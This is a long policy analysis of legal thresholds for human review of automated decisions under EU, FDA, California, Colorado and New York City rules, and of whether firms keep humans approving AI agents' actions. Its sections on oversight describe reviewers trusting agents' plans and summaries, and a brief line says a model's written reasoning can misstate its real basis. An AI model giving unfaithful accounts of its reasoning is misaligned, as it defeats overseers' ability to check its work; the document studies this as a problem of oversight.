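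In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score estimating how likely someone is to repay. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA wouldn't disclose how it had weighted the applicant's data. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

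A loan officer who nearly always follows the score therefore doesn't take it outside Article 22. The court didn't set a percentage for how often an officer must depart from the score. An officer who does so in 1% of cases presumably draws on it strongly, and one who does so in 40% probably doesn't, but national courts will have to decide the cases in between. A lender that wants to stay outside the article needs its own record of how often its officers disagreed with the score and why.

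When a decision falls outside Article 22, the applicant mainly loses the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the court held in 2025 to mean an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. The article never required error rates, so avoiding it doesn't remove that evidence. An impact assessment can still be required even if a person makes every decision, because that duty doesn't depend on the word "solely".

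### The AI Act looks at the task

Under the AI Act, adding a reviewer is rarely enough. Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
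- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. A credit-scoring system therefore stays high-risk even if an officer carefully reviews every case. Under the article on human oversight, the provider of such a system must also supply evidence about the reviewer.

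The exemption lifts nearly all of the Act's evidence requirements for high-risk systems, but the provider must still write down why the system qualifies before selling it and show authorities this assessment if they ask. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### Software a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must support a health professional, not a patient, and must work from medical information without analysing images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer doesn't intend them to "rely primarily" on it.

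The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted this narrowly and treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The January 2026 version is looser, and says the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This is an enforcement policy, so the software may still legally be a device. Urgent decisions remain a problem for developers, because a doctor who has two minutes to treat a patient can't study the reasoning behind an alert.

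If the exclusion applies, the developer does not have to give the FDA a clinical study, benchmark results or an application. The guidance still recommends telling clinicians how the software works, what data it relies on and how the developer validated it. This evidence goes to busy clinicians, and the FDA does not check its quality.

Generative AI does not fit the independent-review condition well. If a recommendation quotes the relevant paragraph of a guideline, a doctor can check it against the guideline. But the experiments with planted hints suggest that the model's own written reasoning is a poor substitute for the guideline.

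### California and Colorado start on the same day

Under the most precise test of a reviewer, written by California's privacy regulator, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a score of 34 out of 100 and clicks "reject" fails this test. If the recruiter opens the application and considers it, the rules on automated decision-making no longer apply.

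Earlier drafts of California's rules would have covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision, including an output used as a key factor. The regulator dropped this in 2025, so a score can now be the main factor in a decision without triggering the rules, as long as a qualified person really considers it. An employer still covered by the rules can refuse applicants an opt-out from a hiring tool if the tool works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer would need test results to show both.

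A human reviewer doesn't remove every duty, even in California. Separate civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, cover systems that only help a person make an employment decision. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and evidence of bias testing, or the absence of testing, can count in a discrimination case.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date for both Colorado's law and California's rules, and described their thresholds as "vastly different".

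Colorado's threshold is much easier to cross. 葉 (2026) explains in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that an output materially influences a decision if its effect is more than trivial, which includes ranking, scoring or recommending. How small an effect counts as trivial is still in dispute. The attorney general's first draft rules offered a lower and a higher standard. The October draft contains a presumption of material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow that presumption. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

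Companies that cross the threshold have to prove little under Colorado's new law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the law drops the requirement for impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as mainly transparency, notice, records and human review. An applicant who gets a bad result can ask for a meaningful human review afterwards, so the company must provide this review and cannot use it to avoid the law's requirements. The attorney general has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

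### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest experience with a threshold of this kind. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bans employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

The law covers "simplified output", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes that the law does not apply to employers as long as human managers play the predominant role. It also describes proposed state bills that would end this exclusion and let applicants sue.

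An employer inside the threshold must have an auditor calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. In the rules' example, employers selected 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 18 of 41 Native American applicants (44%), a ratio of 0.85. With only 41 applicants, the Native American rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%, which would put the ratio between about 0.6 and 1.1. The city does not require the auditor to report this range. The auditor could also have left the group out, because it makes up less than 2% of the sample.

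New York City's law on automated employment decision tools sets no pass mark for audits. According to the official answers in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer doesn't have to produce even this limited evidence if it decides that its managers matter more than the tool.

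### The search for 391 employers' audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt in autumn 2023 to find out how many employers were complying. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search like job applicants. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of recent employers of the university's graduates, leading internship providers, and companies from a pilot study. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers about anything the students had missed.

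| | Employers | Bias audits found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

An outsider can't tell how many of the 373 employers without a published audit broke the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". An employer may not use a tool the law covers, or may have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it is hiding or has posted somewhere obscure. Only some of these would be violations. If 30 of the 391 employers were using tools the law covers, 18 audits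 would mean 60% compliance, but if 200 were, the same 18 would mean 9%.

Much depends on the employers' own judgement. Of the 26 that responded, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The published audits probably also give too favourable a picture. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a poor result makes commercial sense, since a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case far more expensive than the maximum city fine, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year.

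### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's official auditor, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. A spokesperson had told Columbia News Service, for its article *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, that the city had received no complaints. That is weaker evidence of compliance if most complaints would not have reached the department.

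Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit, so the check could reveal bad audits but not employers that should have had an audit and didn't. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were unlikely to produce such evidence.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling, expert help with reviewing audits, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, which is the measure most needed to address null compliance.

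Enforcement may be getting tougher under a new commissioner. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new analytics division, and an early focus on areas including algorithmic decision-making. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It is unclear whether the department has brought a case against an employer for wrongly deciding that the law didn't apply.

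### One hiring system, four versions

Suppose a company with offices in Dublin and New York receives 10,000 applications for graduate jobs. It could use the same foundation model in several ways. The AI Act column describes the position once the high-risk rules apply.

| What the system does | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises each application, and a recruiter reads both | Outside, because the recruiter decides | Possibly exempt as preparatory work, but high-risk if it evaluates the applicant | Probably outside, since a plain summary isn't a score, tag or recommendation |
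| Scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a recruiter decides | Depends how strongly the recruiter draws on the score | High-risk | Inside only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions |
| Rejects everyone below 40 | Inside | High-risk | Inside |
| Proposes the same rejections, and a recruiter confirms each one | Inside if the review is a token gesture | High-risk | Depends on what else the recruiter considers |

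An AI-generated summary of a job application can determine who gets an interview. If it leaves out two years of relevant work and the recruiter only skims the original, the omission could hurt the applicant as much as a low score. New York City would not require anyone to test for such omissions.

Under the scoring version of the city's test, a small change in the weights an employer puts on paper can decide whether it needs an audit. If a recruiter gives equal weight to the score, the degree, work experience, a writing sample and references, each counts for 20% and the company doesn't need an audit, but it does if the score counts for 24% and the others for 19% each. The stated weights can also understate the score's influence. When nearly every applicant has a good degree and good references, those criteria barely separate them, so a score with 20% of the weight could determine most of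 the ranking.

If the system proposes 8,000 rejections, a recruiter who spends ten seconds confirming each one will finish in about 22 hours, while one who spends two minutes on each will need about 267 hours. The ten-second review would probably fail the tests in both European and Californian privacy law, but an authority would first have to learn how long the recruiter spent on each rejection.

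### Does this reward nominal review?

The case for these thresholds is that evidence is expensive and should be required where it matters most. A city that demanded an annual audit of every tool a recruiter consults, even briefly, would make employers spend a lot of money auditing trivial software. The thresholds also give companies a reason to keep people in charge of important decisions. *Null Compliance* accepts that the way out of Local Law 144 could have this benefit, but argues that employers should have much less discretion.

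Human review can remove the duty to audit entirely while leaving most of the harm. Suppose the system wrongly proposes to reject 400 qualified applicants. A careful recruiter might reverse 300 of those rejections, while a hurried one might reverse only 20, leaving 380 people wrongly rejected. If both employers can describe the recruiter's judgement as the main factor in the decision, New York City does not require either to have the system audited.

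The employer could measure the difference fairly easily by mixing 100 applications that experts have marked as qualified into the proposed rejections, without telling the recruiter, and counting how many the recruiter rescues. If the recruiter rescues 60, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69%. None of the six rules requires such a test, although the quality of the review is the only reason to require less of the system.

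*Null Compliance* recommends making the law depend on a system's purpose. Any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would be covered, however the employer claims to use it. The AI Act's rule on profiling already works roughly this way. A purpose test is a clear improvement because an outsider can see what a product is for much more easily than how much a recruiter trusts it, though it would also cover some tools that hardly affect anyone. Lawmakers could then reduce the duties for employers that prove their reviewers catch errors.

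Even if New York City kept its present threshold, it would help to make the smaller change of requiring each employer with a scoring tool to post either an audit or a page explaining why it owes none. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether the law covers them as "unfettered", and an employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to publish anything. Under the new rule, an employer that had such a tool and posted neither an audit nor an explanation would plainly be breaking the law.

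## Does uncertainty about evidence lead developers to limit autonomy?

Some companies have a person approve each action an AI system takes because this reduces their legal obligations. Others may do it because they can't tell what evidence a regulator would accept for a system that acts alone. In finance, where most of the direct testimony comes from, this uncertainty seems to make firms more cautious. But fear of lawsuits, wary customers and unreliable systems also make firms cautious, and some of these seem to matter more than uncertainty about evidence.

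### The decision in numbers

Suppose a company can sell an agent in two versions, one that acts alone and one that needs a person to approve each action.

| Version | If the regulator accepts the evidence | If it doesn't | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Gains 100 | Loses 60 | p |
| Reviewed | Gains 60 | Loses 60 | 0.9 |

The reviewed version is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 60 = 48. The autonomous version is worth 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60, which exceeds 48 only if p is above 67.5%. A company that puts p at 60% will keep the reviewer, even though it thinks the regulator would probably accept the autonomous version.

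In the model, unclear requirements affect developers differently from strict ones. If the regulator published a demanding test that cost 30 to pass, a company confident of passing would earn 70 from autonomy and drop the reviewer. A strict regulator that publishes its test could therefore end up with more autonomous products on the market than a lenient one whose requirements are unclear.

It also shows how much a clear answer would be worth. If the company with p at 60% could learn the verdict before choosing, it would have a 60% chance of building the autonomous version and gaining 100, and a 40% chance of building the reviewed version and gaining 48. Its expected gain would be 79.2, which is 31.2 more than without the answer.

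### What financial firms report

The closest thing to a direct test is three roundtables that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), the firms' risk departments were cautious about AI, which could delay its use. Two possible reasons were a shortage of people who understood the technology and risk staff's wish to be able to demonstrate compliance "comprehensively". The second is close to the hypothesis. Participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. The summary gives no counts, and it mostly concerns delay rather than keeping a person in the loop.

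In *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response to a call for views from British regulators, UK Finance, a trade body for about 300 firms, writes that firms don't know how much human oversight regulators expect of agents, or when, and so find it hard to be confident that they comply. One use of AI took 18 months to get approval, which seemed longer than its risk justified. UK Finance guessed that the reasons included staffing, skills and regulatory caution.

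The lobby group UK Finance complains of uncertainty, but it asked regulators not to issue guidance on agents yet. Most of the roundtable participants also saw no need for detailed AI rules. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* reports that many people who gave the Bank feedback saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption.

This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. If unclear requirements hurt firms as much as they do in the model, firms should be asking for clarification. Some may fear the answer, because a firm that already runs an agent where requirements are unclear keeps its gain of 100 until someone objects, and a clear "no" would end that. UK Finance's explanation, that early guidance would fit a changing technology badly, is also plausible.

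One of its complaints is that British payment rules require strong customer authentication, which limits how far an agent can make several purchases on a customer's behalf. A firm that asks the customer to confirm each purchase for this reason is following a rule it understands, not responding to uncertainty.

In the United States, a column in American Banker argues that applying the 2011 model guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty that slowed "thoughtful deployment". Another American Banker column, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, describes traditional validation before launch as "nearly impossible" for tools whose behaviour keeps changing afterwards. If that is right, a published standard would help less than it does in the model, because banks have trouble producing the evidence as well as guessing what evidence regulators will accept.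 Both are opinion pieces, and neither gives figures on how much autonomy banks withheld.

Evidence from health and law is more indirect. UpDoc's insulin app leaves the dose to a fixed algorithm that applies a doctor's rules, as the hypothesis predicts. But that design also makes the app comparable with an older device and protects patients from a model's mistakes, so the design alone doesn't show why UpDoc chose it.

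Lawyers can use AI to draft court papers without a regulator approving the tool first. They check its output because they are responsible for what they file. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. This leaves some uncertainty about evidence, because lawyers have to decide how much checking is enough.

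### Other reasons to keep a reviewer

A company might keep the reviewer even if it knew the regulator would accept both versions. It would then gain 60 for certain from the reviewed agent. If it gained 100 from the autonomous agent but faced 45 in extra legal claims, it would be left with only 55. The 45 could also be sales lost to distrustful customers or the cost of fixing the agent's mistakes.

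Liability is a worry for banks. UK Finance lists it separately from human oversight and says that when several agents act in a chain, it can be hard to find out whose error caused a loss. The American Banker column on model guidance reports that since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. It adds that AI suppliers use their contracts to cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank pays its supplier $500,000 a year and the agent causes losses of $5 million, the bank could bear $4.5 million itself.

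The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security standards, asked people in financial services what was holding back AI adoption and published their answers in *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026).

| Barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 54% |
| Lack of AI expertise | 45% |
| Lack of trust in AI outputs | 45% |
| Unclear regulatory requirements | 36% |
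| Unclear return on investment | 29% |
| Budget | 25% |
| Older systems | 22% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 5% |

Unclear regulation concerned more than a third of respondents, but unreliable output and a lack of skills each concerned more. These categories overlap. A bank without AI experts will find most requirements unclear, and one that doesn't trust a model's answers will struggle to prove to others that they are right. The question was about adopting AI in general, so the responses can't show why a firm that had already adopted an agent kept a person in charge of it.

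The effect is easier to isolate in ordinary software development, because programmers usually don't need a regulator's approval to use a coding agent. If uncertainty about regulatory evidence were the main reason for human review, programmers would do little of it.

Developers often limit the autonomy of AI agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers described how they supervise coding agents. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked. Another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Both choices depended on how serious a mistake would be, not on what a regulator would accept.

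Reliability and stakes are therefore enough on their own to make firms require human review. Uncertainty about evidence may still add to that review in regulated fields. A good test would be to compare how much autonomy American and Canadian banks gave similar agents before and after April 2026, when American agencies excluded generative AI from their model guidance and little else changed. This comparison would tell us more than another round of interviews.

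### The 93% figure

The survey is also the main evidence against the hypothesis. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release of 9 June 2026, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance*, reports that 62% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those using agents had given them "some form of autonomy". CIO Dive repeated this as 93% of the firms "giving the agents autonomy". Taken alone, these figures suggest that uncertainty is holding back few organisations, if any.

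The full report breaks the figure down:

| Autonomy given to agents | Share of those using agents |
|---|---|
| None: people make all decisions | 7% |
| Limited: the agent does tasks under active human oversight | 55% |
| Conditional: it acts alone in low-risk cases, within set limits | 33% |
| High: it acts alone on critical actions | 5% |

The report describes the 55% as "human in the loop". So 62% of those using agents kept people closely involved, and 38% let agents act alone at least sometimes. Among all respondents, including those at organisations without agents, about 24% worked somewhere that allowed conditional or high autonomy, including about 3% whose organisations allowed high autonomy.

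The sample may also be unrepresentative. The Alliance collected 340 responses between 15 January and 1 March 2026, mainly through its own members, partner organisations and industry events. People who attend AI security events may work for firms that are unusually enthusiastic or nervous about AI. Several respondents could work for the same bank, and some worked for cloud companies or regulators. The survey's definition of an agent included simple task bots. If everyone who reported using agents answered the question on autonomy, the 5% is only about 11 people. Anjuna, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents.

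Another survey, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. That is roughly in line with 62%, but the number of firms using agents doesn't show how many let them act alone.

The breakdown fits the decision model fairly well. If a rejected product lost the company 10 instead of 60, autonomy would be worthwhile once p passed about 57%, so companies should give their agents autonomy first where failure would lose them little. But a company that cared only about reliability would do the same. The survey rules out the claim that uncertainty stops autonomy altogether, but it shows little else.

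### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Human review is worth its cost only if reviewers notice when the system is wrong. Experiments suggest that they often don't.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. These were specialists doing their own job, so a clerk approving refunds proposed by an AI agent might well do worse.

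Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people outperformed the AI and hurt where the AI outperformed people. The experiments are from 2023 or earlier and today's models are much stronger, so human reviewers may now make more decisions worse. They can still be useful, because average accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer whose job is to stop one disastrous payment a year.

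Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced over-reliance on AI with interfaces that forced people to think, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's answer. People gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, which may be why few companies use them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues show what review looks like when nobody is running an experiment. They interviewed the 17 developers in July and August 2025. All were regular users of agents, and 12 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The developers supervised agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning the work together with the agent, watching it work, and checking the result. They rarely did the third. When they checked results, they relied on four shortcuts:

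- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had "reviewed every line", and the lines "looked legit". An auditor would find a complete record of human review, but it would prove very little about the code.

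The study didn't measure error rates, so it doesn't show how many bugs the shortcuts let through. Most of the tasks were small, which made skipping live monitoring fairly reasonable. But the participants were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, and a reviewer with less expertise and more work would probably take more shortcuts.

### A hundred hours of review a day

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 100 hours, so the company needs more than 12 people working eight hours a day on nothing else. A single reviewer would have about 14 seconds per action.

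The company could send only the riskiest actions to a person. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions are wrong, and tired reviewers who see everything catch 12 of them. Suppose software instead selects the riskiest 5%, and those 100 actions contain 10 of the errors. A reviewer with time to think catches 9. This review takes five hours instead of 100 and catches three fewer errors. The result depends on how well the software identifies risky actions, so the company should also check a random sample of the other 1,900.

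Approval records can also help a company decide whether it still needs the reviewer. If reviewers override 4 of 2,000 actions, either the agent is very good or the reviewers aren't paying attention. The company can find out which by planting errors, like the qualified applications mixed into a recruiter's rejections. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, they are finding about 40%, so the 4 overrides suggest around 10 real errors, 6 of which went through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and that all 4 overrides were correct.

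### Regulators have doubts too

In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions "is unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance might be necessary. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough.

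Breeden also reported that trading firms currently let AI act alone mostly on lower-risk work such as research, and that shoppers mostly use agents for recommendations and complete the purchase themselves. She expected both to change, perhaps quickly.

Officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board had made similar points in May. They considered human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

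In its June consultation, the Financial Stability Board wrote that people can't practically monitor agents' decisions in real time as use grows. It said that having a person approve every decision can still be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. To keep oversight from being nominal, it suggested that firms investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them.

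The Bank of Japan announced the Board's final report in October. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The Board lets firms choose the triggers, so a bank still has to guess whether its supervisor will accept them.

People in the industry share these doubts. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run a consortium of AI experts from finance and technology. In February, its members said that keeping a human in the loop could become strained as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In June, according to the Bank's minutes, they observed that firms widely rely on having a human in the loop even though it isn't always practical. They suggested more wargaming,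 in which testers simulate what could go wrong and see how the system responds.

These doubts affect the developer's choice. If q is the chance that the regulator accepts the reviewed version, autonomy is the better choice whenever p is above 0.75q. With q at 0.9, the threshold is the original 67.5%. If regulators lose faith in human review and q falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to 52.5%. But the reviewed version is then worth only 24, and at q = 0.5 it is worth nothing. A company that can no longer count on review, and still doesn't know what evidence would justify autonomy, may not launch either version.

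### Designs that produce evidence

A developer can also limit what the agent can do, so that less depends on its judgement or a reviewer's. The Financial Stability Board recommends several such limits, including giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring approval for payments above a set value. The consortium's members discussed "execution boundaries", which keep a model's unpredictable reasoning separate from the software that carries out its decisions.

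| Design | Evidence it generates | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Tests showing that the system blocks forbidden actions, and a log of attempts | Whether the permitted actions are correct |
| Spending limits | A maximum possible loss | Errors below the limit |
| Reversible actions | Counts of errors found and undone, and how long that took | Errors nobody notices in time |
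| Staged release | Error rates in real use, from growing samples | Rare errors, and customers unlike the early ones |
| Changes agreed with the regulator | Results on tests the regulator has already accepted | Anything outside the agreement |

Spending limits give the strongest evidence for the least work. If ordinary payment software caps an agent's total refunds at $5,000 a day, the bank can't lose more than that a day through the agent's refunds, whatever the model does.

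Narrow permissions work the same way but are harder to get right. An agent that can read every customer's account to answer a question about one has more access than it needs, and testers may not notice because its answers are correct. The Board therefore suggests monitoring which tools and records an agent uses.

Making an agent's actions reversible gives people time to check them. A bank could hold each refund for 24 hours and have someone check 100 random ones each day, which takes five hours. Each error the checker finds improves the estimate of the agent's error rate and can be fixed before the money leaves. The delay may be too long for a product whose selling point is speed.

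In a staged release, the company starts with a few customers and adds more as evidence accumulates. By the rule of three, the company would have to check 30,000 actions and find no serious errors to support a claim that the serious-error rate is below 0.01%. At three minutes per action, the checks would take 1,500 hours, so the company would have to rely partly on complaints and automated checks, which miss some errors.

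Agreeing on changes in advance is the only one of these designs that directly reduces uncertainty about evidence. The FDA did this with UpDoc's software updates, under a predetermined change control plan. European insurers do something similar with the models they use to calculate capital. The supervisor approves a policy that separates major changes, which need new approval, from minor ones.

A bank and its supervisor could apply the idea to autonomy. Suppose the bank's AI agent issues refunds, but staff must approve any over $50. The two could agree to raise the limit to $100 once the bank has checked a random sample of 3,000 refunds and found no more than three serious errors, which would support a serious error rate below about 0.26% with 95% confidence. They could also agree to return the limit to $50 if a later sample does worse. The bank would then know what the results would allow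 its agent to do before it spent any money on testing.
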